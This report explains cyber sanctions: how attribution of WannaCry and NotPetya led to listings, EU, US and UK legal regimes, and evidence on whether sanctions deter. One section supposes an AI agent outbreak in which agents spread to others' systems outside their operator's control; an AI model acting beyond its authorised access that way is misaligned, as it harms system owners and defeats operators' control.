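# Cyber sanctions after attribution: how they are imposed, whether they change behaviour, and how they could apply to an AI agent outbreak

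## What cyber sanctions are and how they follow attribution

Cyber sanctions are restrictions that a government places on named people and organisations because it holds them responsible for a cyber-attack or for helping with one. The usual restrictions are an asset freeze, a travel ban and a ban on doing business with the target. The United States first used sanctions this way in 2015 and the European Union in 2020. In July 2026 the EU's list held only 27 people and 11 organisations, according to *Sanctions against cyber-attacks* by the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers take such decisions.

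A cyber sanction needs a named target, so it comes after attribution, which is a finding about who carried out or directed an attack. Formally naming a target is called a listing, or a designation in the US. Most of the writing on cyber sanctions discusses two attacks from 2017, both of which led to EU listings in 2020.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry, which began on 12 May 2017, was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to release them. It spread between Windows computers without anyone clicking on anything. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reported more than 200,000 infected computers in at least 100 countries, while the British Foreign Office (2017) reported 300,000 in 150 countries. In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run public hospitals and related services, and health officials estimated that it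 cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. That evening a security researcher activated a kill-switch in the code, which stopped it from locking more machines. The attackers collected about $35,000 in ransom and did perhaps $4 billion of damage, according to *Attribution* (2021), a study of the first EU cyber sanctions from the Berlin research institute SWP. In December 2017 the White House blamed North Korea, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017), and Britain blamed the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers.

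NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017. The attackers had tampered with the update mechanism of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and the code then spread by itself through the networks of companies that used it. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. *Attribution* reports about 49,000 affected systems in 65 countries and an estimated $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk and the freight company TNT Express each put their own losses above $300 million. In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military. The White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", CNN (2018) reported.

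### From evidence to public blame

Between the infected computer and the minister's statement lie three layers of attribution, and different people are in charge of each.

The bottom layer is technical evidence. Investigators compare the malicious code, the servers behind it and the attackers' habits with those of earlier attacks. In the case of WannaCry, they found that the attackers had reused file passwords from the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, and the security firm Symantec found earlier test versions that resembled the Lazarus Group's tools. *Attribution* names two security researchers who still doubted that the attack came from North Korea. Technical evidence mostly links one attack to others. It seldom reveals who carried out an attack or who ordered it, because hacker groups copy each other's code and sometimes plant false clues. Islamic State was the first suspect in the 2015 attack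 on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde, but investigators later concluded that Russians had staged it to look like Islamic State's work.

Intelligence agencies then add information from their own sources and state how confident they are in their judgement. Tom Bossert, the White House adviser who announced the American finding on WannaCry, said officials had considered classified information alongside the attackers' methods, tools and infrastructure. "We can't do it wrong and we can't rush it," Bossert told reporters, according to eWeek. In June 2017 American and British agencies linked the attack to North Korea's military intelligence service with only moderate confidence. By December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it "highly likely" that the Lazarus Group was involved.

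The top layer is the public statement, which is a political decision. The British announcement on NotPetya separates this decision from the analysts' assessment. In the notes, the Foreign Office first gives the cyber centre's assessment that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, then adds that, given this assessment "and the broader context", the government has judged the Kremlin responsible. The second claim is wider, and ministers rather than analysts answer for it. A government may also decide to keep quiet, for instance because the evidence is thin, because a statement would expose a source or because relations with the other state are already in crisis.

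*Attribution* treats the law as a separate level. Lawyers have to classify the incident as ordinary crime, espionage or a breach of international law, and a prosecutor has to prove the case to a court's standard, for which secret intelligence is of limited use. A government can therefore be confident enough to accuse someone publicly well before it could secure a conviction.

Naming an attacker has no legal effect by itself. It does not freeze accounts or require banks, employers or border guards to do anything. When the White House blamed Russia for NotPetya, it promised "international consequences", but an official who was asked what these were replied: "We are not going to forecast our moves" (Government Executive, *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*, 2018). The US Treasury imposed sanctions that cited NotPetya the following month, but this required a separate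 legal act. Any harm the accusation alone does to the accused is diplomatic or reputational, and the accuser also risks retaliation from the other state.

*New Sanctioning Regime against External Cyber-Attacks* (Wahl, 2019) explains that an EU listing does not amount to blaming a state, and that each member government remains free to decide whether to do so. The EU can therefore freeze the assets of a Russian military unit without formally finding Russia responsible.

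### What a listing does to a person

Suppose the EU lists a programmer who has a bank account and a flat in one of its member states. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2019), the bank must prevent any use of the money, including moving it from one account to another. The programmer's card stops working, and the bank also freezes any rent that a tenant pays into the account. The programmer still owns the flat but may not sell, let or mortgage it. The regulation also bars everyone else from making money or other economic resources available to a listed person, directly or indirectly, which rules out both wages from a new employer and a loan from a friend. A national authority may release some of the frozen money or allow a payment so that the programmer can pay for food, rent, medicine or a lawyer.

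People listed under the EU's other sanctions regimes describe similar effects. The Turkish news site bianet reported that Hüseyin Doğru, a journalist living in Germany, may not work or earn money, and that the freeze has reached his wife's accounts. In Newswav's *Swiss-Russian claims EU Council ignored Court's sanctions annulment*, Pumpyanskiy, who was listed in 2022, recalls losing banking services first, then mobile phone, home internet and insurance services. Both descriptions come from the men themselves, and neither case concerns hacking. They still give a fair idea of how a freeze affects someone who lives in Europe, though it would affect a military hacker in Moscow with no European bank account far less.

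A travel ban is simpler. According to the Council of the EU, it stops a listed person from entering the EU or passing through it by land, air or sea, so they cannot even change planes in Frankfurt. It applies only to people, so a listed company faces only the asset freeze.

American sanctions work through the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which keeps the SDN List, its main list of blocked persons. Blocking means freezing, and OFAC stresses that it does not seize the property, since the owner keeps title but cannot use it. A courier who finds that a blocked person has an interest in a parcel must keep it and may not send it back. Listing also bans dealings with the person beyond money and property already in American hands. For example, an American company generally may not sell a listed hacker a software subscription or rent them a server, wherever they are, unless OFAC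 issues a licence or an exemption applies.

Third parties have to comply with these sanctions. US sanctions bind US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, everyone inside the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. Foreigners outside these groups also break the rules if they cause an American to breach them. EU sanctions apply in all member states and forbid EU citizens and organisations to make funds available to anyone listed.

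### How sanctions differ from other responses

Governments can also respond to a cyber-attack in other ways, and they often use several at once. *Guardian of the Galaxy* (Pawlak, Biersteker and colleagues, 2019), an EU research institute's volume on cyber sanctions, sorts the mainly American responses from 2014 to 2019 into criminal indictments, financial sanctions (in which it includes travel bans), trade measures and diplomatic measures.

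An indictment opens a criminal case, whereas a sanctions listing takes effect at once, without a trial or an arrest, but cannot send anyone to prison. In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* sets out what each man allegedly did, including which of them wrote parts of the NotPetya code, but notes that the charges are "merely accusations". Prosecutors would have to prove them beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction on the wire fraud charges alone could bring 20 years in prison or more, but a U.S. court cannot imprison the officers while they stay in Russia.

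Expelling diplomats punishes the state through its embassy staff, who may have had nothing to do with the hack, and does not affect the hackers' money. Export controls restrict what a target can buy. One such control is the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. An organisation on that list may still have a working bank account, whereas one on the SDN List has lost access to any funds under US jurisdiction.

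Counter-hacking is the most direct response because it targets the attacker's own machines. In 2018 the United States adopted a doctrine called "defend forward", under which its military disrupts hostile cyber activity at the source. Pawlak and colleagues cite an American operation that wiped a database Iran's paramilitary forces had used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Few EU states have the technical means for such operations. *Attribution* also warns that hacking into foreign networks in peacetime may violate another state's sovereignty and can damage the systems of innocent third parties. Sanctions carry less of that risk because a government imposes them through banks and borders under its own control.

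### How the regimes came about

In late 2014 hackers attacked Sony Pictures, and the White House accused North Korea. On 2 January 2015 President Obama signed *Executive Order 13687* (Federal Register, 2015), and the Treasury imposed sanctions on ten individuals and three North Korean organisations, including an intelligence agency (MPR News, *Obama authorizes new sanctions on North Korea over Sony hack*, 2015). Officials described this as the first time the United States had used sanctions to respond to a direct cyber-attack on an American company (Dwyer, *President Obama Sanctions North Korea After Sony Cyberattack*, 2015).

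That order applied to only one country, so it could not be used against hackers elsewhere. Three months later, on 1 April 2015, Obama signed another that covered significant "malicious cyber-enabled activities", whoever carried them out. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) presented it as a tool for cases in which existing powers might not reach the attackers. The second order is the basis of the American cyber sanctions programme.

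The EU took longer. On 19 June 2017, five weeks after WannaCry and eight days before NotPetya, the Council adopted the "cyber diplomacy toolbox", a set of joint responses that escalate from dialogue and protest notes to public declarations, sanctions and finally the mutual defence clause in the EU treaties. But the EU had no sanctions law written for cyber-attacks. In October 2018, after an attempted hack of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, EU leaders asked the Council to devise a sanctions regime for them, according to EUR-Lex's *EU restrictive measures against cyber-attacks*. The Council adopted the regime on 17 May 2019 and made the first listings more than a year later.

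Britain helped to create the EU's cyber sanctions regime. After leaving the EU, it replaced that regime in British law with its own rules, the Cyber (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020, at the end of 2020.

### Why AI agents raise the question again

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on computers with little human direction. In an AI agent outbreak, such agents act or spread across other people's systems outside their operator's control.

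To a hospital with locked computers, an outbreak could look much like WannaCry. But someone wrote and released WannaCry, and attribution is meant to identify that person, whereas in an outbreak the agents may have spread to systems nobody sent them to. Investigators might trace the model and the account that ran it and still not know whether to blame the company that built the model, the customer who ran it, a thief who copied it or a government that knew and did nothing. NotPetya posed a milder version of this problem. It is still unclear whether the attackers intended the damage outside Ukraine, but the Foreign Office condemned the "reckless release" of the code anyway. There is therefore some precedent for blaming a state for harm it may not have intended. It is less clear whether that precedent applies to an operator who released nothing on purpose, and a sanctions listing could only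 discourage the next outbreak if it targeted someone who could have prevented this one.

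## Deciding what a cyber sanction is meant to achieve

Before a government puts anyone on a sanctions list, it should decide what the listing is for. Research on sanctions distinguishes three purposes: coercing the target into changing its conduct, constraining it by limiting its means, and signalling publicly that it has broken a rule. A listing can serve several of these purposes and may succeed at one while failing at another, so a government that hasn't decided which it is pursuing can call almost any result a success.

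### What success and failure look like

A coercive sanction is meant to make the target give up some conduct by imposing losses that outweigh the benefits of continuing. However much money the target loses, the sanction succeeds only if it causes the target to do what the government demanded, such as closing down a hacking unit.

A government can constrain a target by cutting off its money, equipment or helpers, whether or not the target changes its mind. This suits targets who will never give in, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, recommend it against groups such as al-Qaeda. A listing that cut a ransomware gang off from its hosting company would succeed if the gang needed months to find another, but would be only a nuisance if the gang found one in an afternoon.

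The audience for a signal may include the target, but also allies, voters and other hackers. The signal succeeds if its audience learns which rule the target broke and shuns the target for it, and fails if the message is vague or the target's standing rises. It can succeed even if the target feels no shame. Biersteker and van Bergeijk mention people the UN had listed for financing terrorism who believed their cause was just but were still shunned by their neighbours.

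The EU set up its cyber sanctions "to deter and respond to" attacks, but deterrence does not fit neatly under any of these headings. It aims to prevent future attacks, whether by the listed person or by somebody else. It relies on penalties, as coercion does, and on other people noticing them, as signalling does. Lorber and Schneider (2015), in *Sanctioning to Deter*, argue that deterrence should be easier than coercion because people are reluctant to give up what they already have. A threat might persuade a state to stay out of a power grid's network, yet fail to make it give up access it has already gained.

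### How often sanctions succeed

Pawlak and colleagues, writing before the EU's first cyber listings, found too few cyber sanctions to judge from, so they looked at other kinds. The most relevant figures come from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials who studied UN sanctions aimed at particular people, organisations or sectors. Its data, described in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues, 2018), cover 23 country regimes divided into 63 episodes.

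Sanctions on one country can last for decades and change purpose, so the researchers divided them into episodes. In the Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019) codebook, a new episode generally begins when a Security Council resolution changes the sanctions' type, target or purpose. Coders then gave each episode two scores for each purpose. The first, from 1 to 5, rates the outcome, such as how far the target met the UN's demands. The second, from 0 to 5, rates how much the sanctions contributed, where 0 means they made matters worse. An episode counts as effective only if it scores at least 4 for outcome and at least 3 for contribution. If a target meets every demand but mainly for other reasons, the sanctions count as ineffective.

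The consortium published preliminary results in 2012 and revised them later:

| Purpose | Effective, preliminary (56 episodes) | Effective, final (63 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13% | 10% |
| Constrain | 42% | 28% |
| Signal | 43% | 27% |
| Overall | 31% | 22% |

The extra episodes alone cannot explain the drop. According to the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), every episode signalled at least one norm, so 43% of 56 means about 24 successes. If all seven extra episodes had been failures, the rate would have fallen only to 38%. The researchers must also have changed their verdict on some episodes or divided them differently. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but coercion has by far the lowest success rate in both versions. The Graduate Institute's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases* announces an update for 2025–26.

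An older and broader study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), found a higher success rate, about one third of 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. The difference may come partly from the scoring. The 1990 edition multiplied an outcome score by a contribution score, each from 1 to 4, and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. A "somewhat successful result" with a modest contribution therefore counted as a success, whereas the consortium classes middling outcomes as mixed.

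Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted only five of the 40 successes that the 1990 edition had found among 115 cases. Pape concluded that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others and that the target had made no real concession in eight. Six more were trade disputes or otherwise did not qualify as sanctions, and three were unclear. One supposed success was the League of Nations' pressure on Greece in 1925, although the League had rejected economic sanctions in favour of a naval demonstration. Pape's corrections look sound in cases like this one, but the test is strict: a sanction passes only if no other explanation for the concession is more credible, so one that merely made military pressure more effective does not count. Since governments nearly always combine sanctions with other measures, five in 115 is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate.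 In 2007 Hufbauer and colleagues still put the success rate at about one third.

Neither study was designed with hackers in mind. Pape defines economic sanctions as measures that reduce a whole country's income, which freezing an intelligence officer's bank account would not do. Hufbauer and colleagues' breakdown by type of target is more useful. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where relations had been cordial beforehand but in only 19% where they had been antagonistic, and most of the successes in the antagonistic cases involved military force or the threat of it. The success rate was 47% against democracies and 28% against autocracies. Russia and North Korea are autocracies on bad terms with the EU, so they belong to the group with the lower success rate in both comparisons. Modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded about half the time.

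The EU's cyber regime also offers only two types of sanction. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that no type of UN sanction was ever effective on its own, and that effective episodes combined between three and four types on average.

### Why a threat may work where a sanction fails

These rates largely leave out targets that gave in before anyone imposed a sanction. Suppose a government threatens to sanction 100 hacking groups. Forty stop, and the government sanctions the other 60, of which six then stop. A study of the imposed sanctions would report a 10% success rate, although 46 of the 100 groups had stopped. The sanctioned groups are also the most stubborn, because the others stopped when threatened. This selection bias affects any study that looks only at imposed sanctions.

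Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe an imposed sanction as a bluff that failed on both sides, because the target underestimated the government's resolve and the government could not convince the target of it. They cite reports that the threat of sanctions helped to persuade Yemen's President Saleh to step down in 2012. The best-known cyber example is from 2015, when Washington was considering sanctions and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking.

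Because of selection bias, the low rates understate what sanctions achieve, but it is unclear by how much, since a group that gave up its plans out of fear looks just like a group that never had any. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, make the same point about cyber deterrence in general, where it is hard to show that a measure caused an outcome. Lorber and Schneider give an example of how this uncertainty can help officials defend sanctions. American officials presented the first sanctions over Crimea as a deterrent, but Russia went on to support separatists in eastern Ukraine. A senior Treasury official later remarked that "we may never know" what further aggression the sanctions had deterred, which may be true but could also be said of sanctions that deterred nothing.

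Threatening sanctions also makes them less effective, because a hacker who has been warned can move money out of reach. A government that wants to deter attacks should still announce what it will punish, but one that wants to constrain a particular person should keep quiet until the asset freeze takes effect. A government can do both by publishing the rule and keeping the names secret until then.

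### When an attack pays

The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) gives the basic condition for deterrence: would-be attackers must expect to be caught and punished, and the punishment must outweigh the gain. For sanctions, this means that an attack pays when

G > p × C

where G is the attacker's gain, p is the chance that a government will blame and list the attacker, and C is what the listing would cost them. The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the condition works.

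Suppose a salaried intelligence officer stands to gain $10,000 from an operation, in pay and better prospects of promotion. The officer has no money abroad, so being listed would only rule out some foreign holidays, worth perhaps $2,000. With a 5% chance of being listed, the expected loss is $100, far less than the gain. Better attribution would not deter the officer, because the $10,000 gain would exceed the $2,000 loss even if listing were certain.

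Suppose a criminal expects to make $200,000 from an attack and hopes to spend a fortune on the Mediterranean coast. A sanctions listing would put savings and property worth $3 million out of reach. If the chance of being listed is 5%, the expected loss is $150,000 and the attack is still profitable. At 10%, the expected loss is $300,000, which is more than the attack would bring in. The break-even point is just under 7%. Better attribution and more frequent listings could therefore deter this person, unless they found a way to spend the money under another name.

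However, the officer's government usually chooses the operation, and its gain may be military or political and hard to express in dollars. Pawlak and colleagues expect cyber sanctions to deter states more readily than the individuals who act for them. This is plausible if a state fears for its reputation or expects wider sanctions to follow. But a European asset freeze on a few officers who have no accounts there does their government almost no harm, so any deterrent effect on the state would have to come from those fears.

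The formula depends on the attacker's own estimate of p, which may be very low. Lorber and Schneider point out that American agencies and companies face millions of attacks a day and that the government can answer only a tiny fraction of them. They recommend clear criteria for listing, applied consistently, so that attackers can at least tell which attacks are likely to bring a response. Stimson Center researchers likewise warn that a government trying to deter "everything" is almost bound to fail. An impatient attacker will also discount a penalty that comes several years after the gain. Finally, the condition assumes that somebody weighed up the attack and chose it, which need not be true of an AI agent outbreak.

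### Does signalling build norms or show weakness?

If most state hackers have little to lose from a listing, the case for listing them depends heavily on signalling. Supporters argue that sanctions make a condemnation believable because they also impose costs on the sender, whose banks have to screen customers and whose companies lose business. A government that accepts these costs shows that it takes the rule the hackers broke seriously. The EU can list someone only if all its member states agree, so each listing also shows allies and opponents that its members are united. The signal may also reach people other than the target. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that sanctions over nuclear programmes deterred others from starting one, even though they did not always stop the countries concerned.

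The opposing view is that a signal without consequences shows how little the sender is prepared to do. Biersteker and van Bergeijk themselves warn that a threat undermines future threats if painful measures do not follow. Pawlak and colleagues add that hackers may not share the sender's norms and could wear a listing as "a badge of honour". According to the Stimson Center, attackers still operate with relative impunity despite the growing number of sanctions and public attributions, and policymakers are often unwilling to accept the drawbacks of imposing consequences that would make a difference. On this view, each further listing of people it cannot hurt shows other attackers that they have little to fear.

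Some scholars count a sanction as at least partly successful whenever it harms the target. Pape objects that no evidence could ever show that a sanction had failed by this standard. Signalling has the same problem if a government counts the announcement itself as success. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium avoids this by asking whether the target was actually stigmatised, and by that standard signalling worked in only about a quarter of episodes.

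The two views partly concern different audiences. A listing can unite allies around a rule without influencing a Russian officer. The argument for signalling is strongest where the EU wants to establish that an act such as attacking hospitals is unacceptable, and where other governments can show they agree by joining in. It is weakest where officials promise that the listing will deter attacks. Repetition then does harm, because every new attack by the same unit is public evidence that the listing did not deter it.

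### Coercion needs a demand and a way off the list

The consortium counts coercion as a purpose only where the UN resolution makes specific demands, such as to stop fighting or join talks. A listing for a past cyber-attack often contains no such demand. When the EU listed the unit behind NotPetya three years after the attack, its officers could not undo it. "Stop hacking us" is a broader demand, and the government making it cannot fully verify compliance because some attacks may go undetected.

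Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that targets comply more readily with narrow demands, such as handing over suspects, than with vague ones, such as improving human rights. A government could use a cyber sanction to demand that a gang release its decryption keys, that a hosting company shut down particular servers or that a state surrender a named suspect. The target can meet each of these demands, and the government can check whether it has.

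The target also needs a reason to comply. Someone already on the list already bears the cost C, and another attack adds nothing to it. Only the prospect of removal from the list, or of something worse, can change their decision. Hufbauer and colleagues therefore treat a promise to lift sanctions as an incentive. They cite Libya, which handed over the suspects in the Pan Am bombing and later gave up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The right to challenge a listing in court protects people whom a government listed wrongly, but it gives those listed rightly no reason to stop.

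Governments find it hard to promise to take a hacker off a sanctions list, since doing so can look like forgiveness. But long-running sanctions have a poor record. In the data that Biersteker and van Bergeijk cite, about 40% of successful attempts to change behaviour succeeded in the first year, while about 60% of the failures had lasted more than three years. Part of this pattern is circular, because sanctions that work end early. Still, a government that never intends to delist a hacker can hope to constrain that person or send a signal to others, but it has little means of coercion left.

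## Choosing the legal authority: EU, US and UK rules

Once a government knows what it wants a listing to achieve, it needs a law that covers both the attack and the person it wants to list. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* (2023) describes the American, EU and British regimes as the most developed, and notes that Australia created its own in December 2021. The choice of regime can determine whether a listing is possible. For example, the EU could list an American who helps a foreign ransomware gang, but since June 2025 the US Treasury has been unable to use its cyber sanctions order against such a person.

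### What counts as a cyber-attack in EU law

The EU regime consists of two texts from May 2019. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2019), Decision 2019/797, contains a travel ban and an asset freeze. Member states enforce the travel ban at their borders. Regulation 2019/796 repeats the asset freeze in a form that binds banks and companies directly. Both texts use the same definitions.

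Gaining access to an information system, interfering with the system, interfering with data and intercepting data each count as a cyber-attack if the owner of the system or data has not authorised the action or the law does not permit it. Ransomware interferes with data by making it inaccessible. Espionage also qualifies, because a spy who reads a ministry's email without changing anything has still gained access to a system. If a hospital hires a security firm to probe the hospital's network, the probe is not a cyber-attack because the hospital has authorised it.

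Under the Council of the EU's regulation, data interference also includes theft of "data, funds, economic resources or intellectual property". *The Rationale and the Perils of Failing to Invoke State Responsibility* (Poli and Sommario, 2023) describes the EU definition as narrower than the American one because it leaves out the theft of funds and trade secrets for gain, but this appears to be a mistake.

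The attack must also be an external threat to the EU or its member states. It meets this test if any one of these is true:

- it comes from outside the EU;
- it uses infrastructure outside the EU;
- the attacker is established or operates outside the EU;
- someone operating outside the EU supports, directs or controls it.

A Belgian who attacks a Belgian hospital from Antwerp falls outside the EU regime if everything involved is in the EU, but using one rented server in Singapore would bring the attack within it. Since hackers routinely work through machines in other countries, requiring a link outside the EU probably excludes few serious attacks. The regime covers threats to critical infrastructure, essential services such as health and banking, elections, classified information and the EU's own institutions, among other things.

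### How serious the attack has to be

The EU regime covers only attacks with a "significant effect". The Council may consider how severe the disruption was, how many people, organisations or member states it affected, how much money the victims lost and how much the attacker gained. It may also consider the amount or sensitivity of the data stolen. Any one of these factors may be enough, and none has a minimum figure. An attack on a single country or a theft that disrupts nothing can therefore qualify.

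Because of this flexibility, a hacker can learn from the EU's list of factors what the Council will consider, but not how much damage is enough for sanctions. The list therefore falls short of the clear criteria that Lorber and Schneider recommend.

A failed attack, like the one in The Hague that prompted the regime, qualifies if it could have had a significant effect. The Council can also respond to significant attacks on other countries or on international organisations when it considers this necessary for the EU's foreign policy objectives. It could therefore impose sanctions over an attack on Ukraine that did not affect any member state.

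### Whom the EU may list

The Council may list people and organisations that are responsible for an attack, those that give it financial, technical or material support or are otherwise involved, and those associated with either group. In March 2026, for instance, it listed the Chinese company Integrity Technology Group for providing products that attackers allegedly used to compromise more than 65,000 devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted restrictive measures against entities*.

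Involvement includes planning, directing or encouraging an attack, and facilitating it "whether by action or omission". A hosting company that ignored repeated warnings about a gang on its servers might qualify for listing under this wording. But the articles do not specify what the company must have known, or whether it must have had a legal duty to act. If neither mattered, anyone who failed to install a security update could count as a facilitator, which the Council almost certainly did not intend. A cautious lawyer would want evidence that the company knew about the attacks and could have stopped them.

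The articles do not require intent either. Intent appears only in the preamble, where recital 8 recommends focusing on attacks that are "wilfully carried out", so that the sanctions have a deterrent effect. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a condition. Recital 8 describes only the attack, so it doesn't settle what someone who helped the attacker must have intended. It also doesn't require the attacker to have intended every consequence. Whoever released NotPetya did so on purpose, even if they never meant to paralyse a Danish shipping company. The word "wilfully" is much harder to apply to an AI agent that attacks a system without being told to.

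### Why governments are not on the list

The EU can freeze a government's assets under its chemical weapons and human rights regimes, but it cannot target governments under its cyber regime. Poli and Sommario trace this partly to uncertainty about when international law makes a state responsible for a cyber operation. They also argue that the EU is badly placed to hold another state responsible, and that most states prefer to keep the law vague so they can respond to each incident as they see fit.

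The exclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the Council may list "entities or bodies", and in 2020 it used this power against the Russian military unit behind NotPetya. Pitsuriak reported in *The EU has imposed sanctions on a Russian network* that the July 2026 sanctions covered Russian intelligence groups as well as hackers and private companies. But a freeze applies only to assets that the listed body owns, holds or controls, so the EU could not freeze the reserves of Russia's central bank by listing a military unit.

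The same caution explains why the Decision separates a listing from a finding that a state is responsible. To hold a state responsible under international law, the accuser must show that the conduct was the state's and broke an international obligation. Many attacks that meet the EU's definition would fail one of these tests. A criminal gang may have no link to any state, and espionage may not break any international rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records a majority view among its experts that copying data remotely does not. If every listing required a finding against a state, the EU could not list the gang or many of the spies.

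The separation also lets governments agree about a particular Russian hacker even when they disagree about Russia. But Poli and Sommario warn that it leaves the law unclear, which could have serious consequences if a cyber-attack amounted to a use of force. The EU can still do the two together. Its July 2026 listings came with a separate statement by its foreign policy chief denouncing Russia's "malicious cyber ecosystem", according to *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

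### The EU's other option, and when the rules expire

The EU can also sanction Russian hackers under its regime against Russian hybrid threats such as sabotage and disinformation. It used that regime in December 2025 against members of military intelligence unit 29155 and the hacking group Cadet Blizzard. European Pravda's *EU expands sanctions against Russia due to hybrid and cyber threats* (2025) put the total under the regime at 59 people and 17 organisations, far more than were on the cyber list the following summer. The Council used both regimes on 16 November 2026. It listed 30 people and one organisation for actions on Russia's behalf, and one more organisation for cyber-attacks on Ukrainian, American and EU targets, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026).

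The Russia sanctions regime suits an attack that is part of a wider campaign. However, listing someone for acting on Russia's behalf comes much closer to blaming Russia, something the cyber regime was designed to avoid. The cyber regime can also be used against criminals and Chinese or Iranian companies, and when nobody is sure which state, if any, was behind the attack.

The EU's cyber sanctions regime now has two expiry dates. The legal framework runs until 18 May 2028, after the Council of the EU (2025) extended it by three years. The listings run until 18 May 2027. The Council last renewed them on 11 May 2026, and eight countries outside the EU, including Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina, agreed to follow, according to The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions*. If the Council did not renew the listings in 2027, the hackers' accounts would be unfrozen, but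 the legal framework would remain in force for another year.

### The American order and its amendments

The American cyber sanctions order of April 2015 is Executive Order 13694. Its original text in the Federal Register (2015) sets three conditions. The activity had to come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, or people there had to direct it. It had to contribute to a "significant threat" to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or be reasonably likely to do so. And it had to have the "purpose or effect" of causing one of four harms:

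- harming computers that support critical infrastructure, or significantly compromising their services;
- significantly compromising critical infrastructure services themselves;
- significantly disrupting a computer or network;
- stealing significant amounts of money, trade secrets or personal data for profit or commercial advantage.

The order also covered people who supported such activity, attempted it or knowingly profited from stolen trade secrets. The Treasury does not have to warn anyone before a listing.

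None of the four harms fitted the theft of a political party's emails very well, because the thieves wanted to influence an election rather than make money. In December 2016 Obama signed Executive Order 13757, which added interference with elections as a fifth harm and attached a list of targets.

President Biden rewrote the test in Executive Order 14144 of 16 January 2025. The new wording, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13*, adds ransomware as a sixth harm and covers attacks on allies and partners as well as Americans. Corrupting stored information now counts, in addition to making a computer unavailable. The Treasury may also list the leaders, senior executives and directors of an organisation that took part, without showing what each of them did.

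Biden's order also lowered the threshold for disruptions, so that neither the disruption nor the threat it poses has to be "significant". The order still requires a significant threat under a separate ground it created, for gaining or seeking unauthorised access to the computers of Americans or allies. This ground would suit a hacker who breaks into a power company's network and waits. The higher threshold makes sense because the hacker has not yet disrupted anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* is therefore not quite right to say that the order removed the "significant" threshold.

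Biden also replaced "purpose or effect" with "purpose of or involve". The Treasury therefore doesn't have to show that a ransomware gang wanted to disrupt a network, only that its activity involved doing so. The main exception is for people who receive or use stolen information, where the Treasury must show they knew it was stolen.

President Trump kept this wider test in June 2025 but limited new listings to foreigners. Executive Order 14306, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), replaced "any person" with "any foreign person" in both parts of the earlier order that allow the Treasury to choose new targets. It did not change the part covering people already named in the annex. Jackson (2025), in *Trump Guts Biden-Era Cyber Order, Ends Sanctions for Domestic Hackers*, wrote that the aim was to prevent the use of cyber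 sanctions as a political weapon against domestic rivals.

The practical loss is probably small, because the order had always concerned activity from abroad and prosecutors can charge Americans at home. But the amendment does not define "foreign person". The 2015 order treats anyone in the United States, including a visitor, as a "United States person". If a foreign person is anyone else, the Treasury could not list a Russian hacker during a visit to the United States.

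### A separate law for stolen trade secrets

The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), or PAIPA, covers significant theft of Americans' trade secrets by foreigners. The theft need not involve a computer, so bribing an engineer for trade secrets would count. As under the original 2015 order, the theft must pose a significant threat to American security, foreign policy or the economy. The U.S. government has used PAIPA against brokers of software exploits. The act could also matter to AI companies, because a model's inner workings may be a trade secret.

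PAIPA limits the president's discretion by requiring a yearly report to Congress on foreigners who knowingly stole trade secrets or benefited from the theft, gave significant support to it, or ran a company that did any of these things. "Knowingly" includes cases where the person should have known, so a company that bought suspiciously cheap chip designs could be reported even if it never asked where they came from.

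For each individual in the report, the president must freeze their property in the United States and bar them from the country. For each company, the president must choose at least five penalties from a menu of twelve:

| Kind of penalty | Items on the menu |
|---|---|
| Property and payments | Freezing property; banning foreign exchange dealings; banning bank transfers |
| Technology | Adding the company to the Entity List |
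| Credit and investment | Refusing Export-Import Bank support; limiting American bank loans to $10 million a year; opposing loans from international lenders; banning investment in its shares or debt |
| Government business | Banning federal purchases from it; restricting its role in US government finance, if it is a financial institution |
| Executives and owners | Barring officers and controlling shareholders from the country; extending penalties to chief executives |

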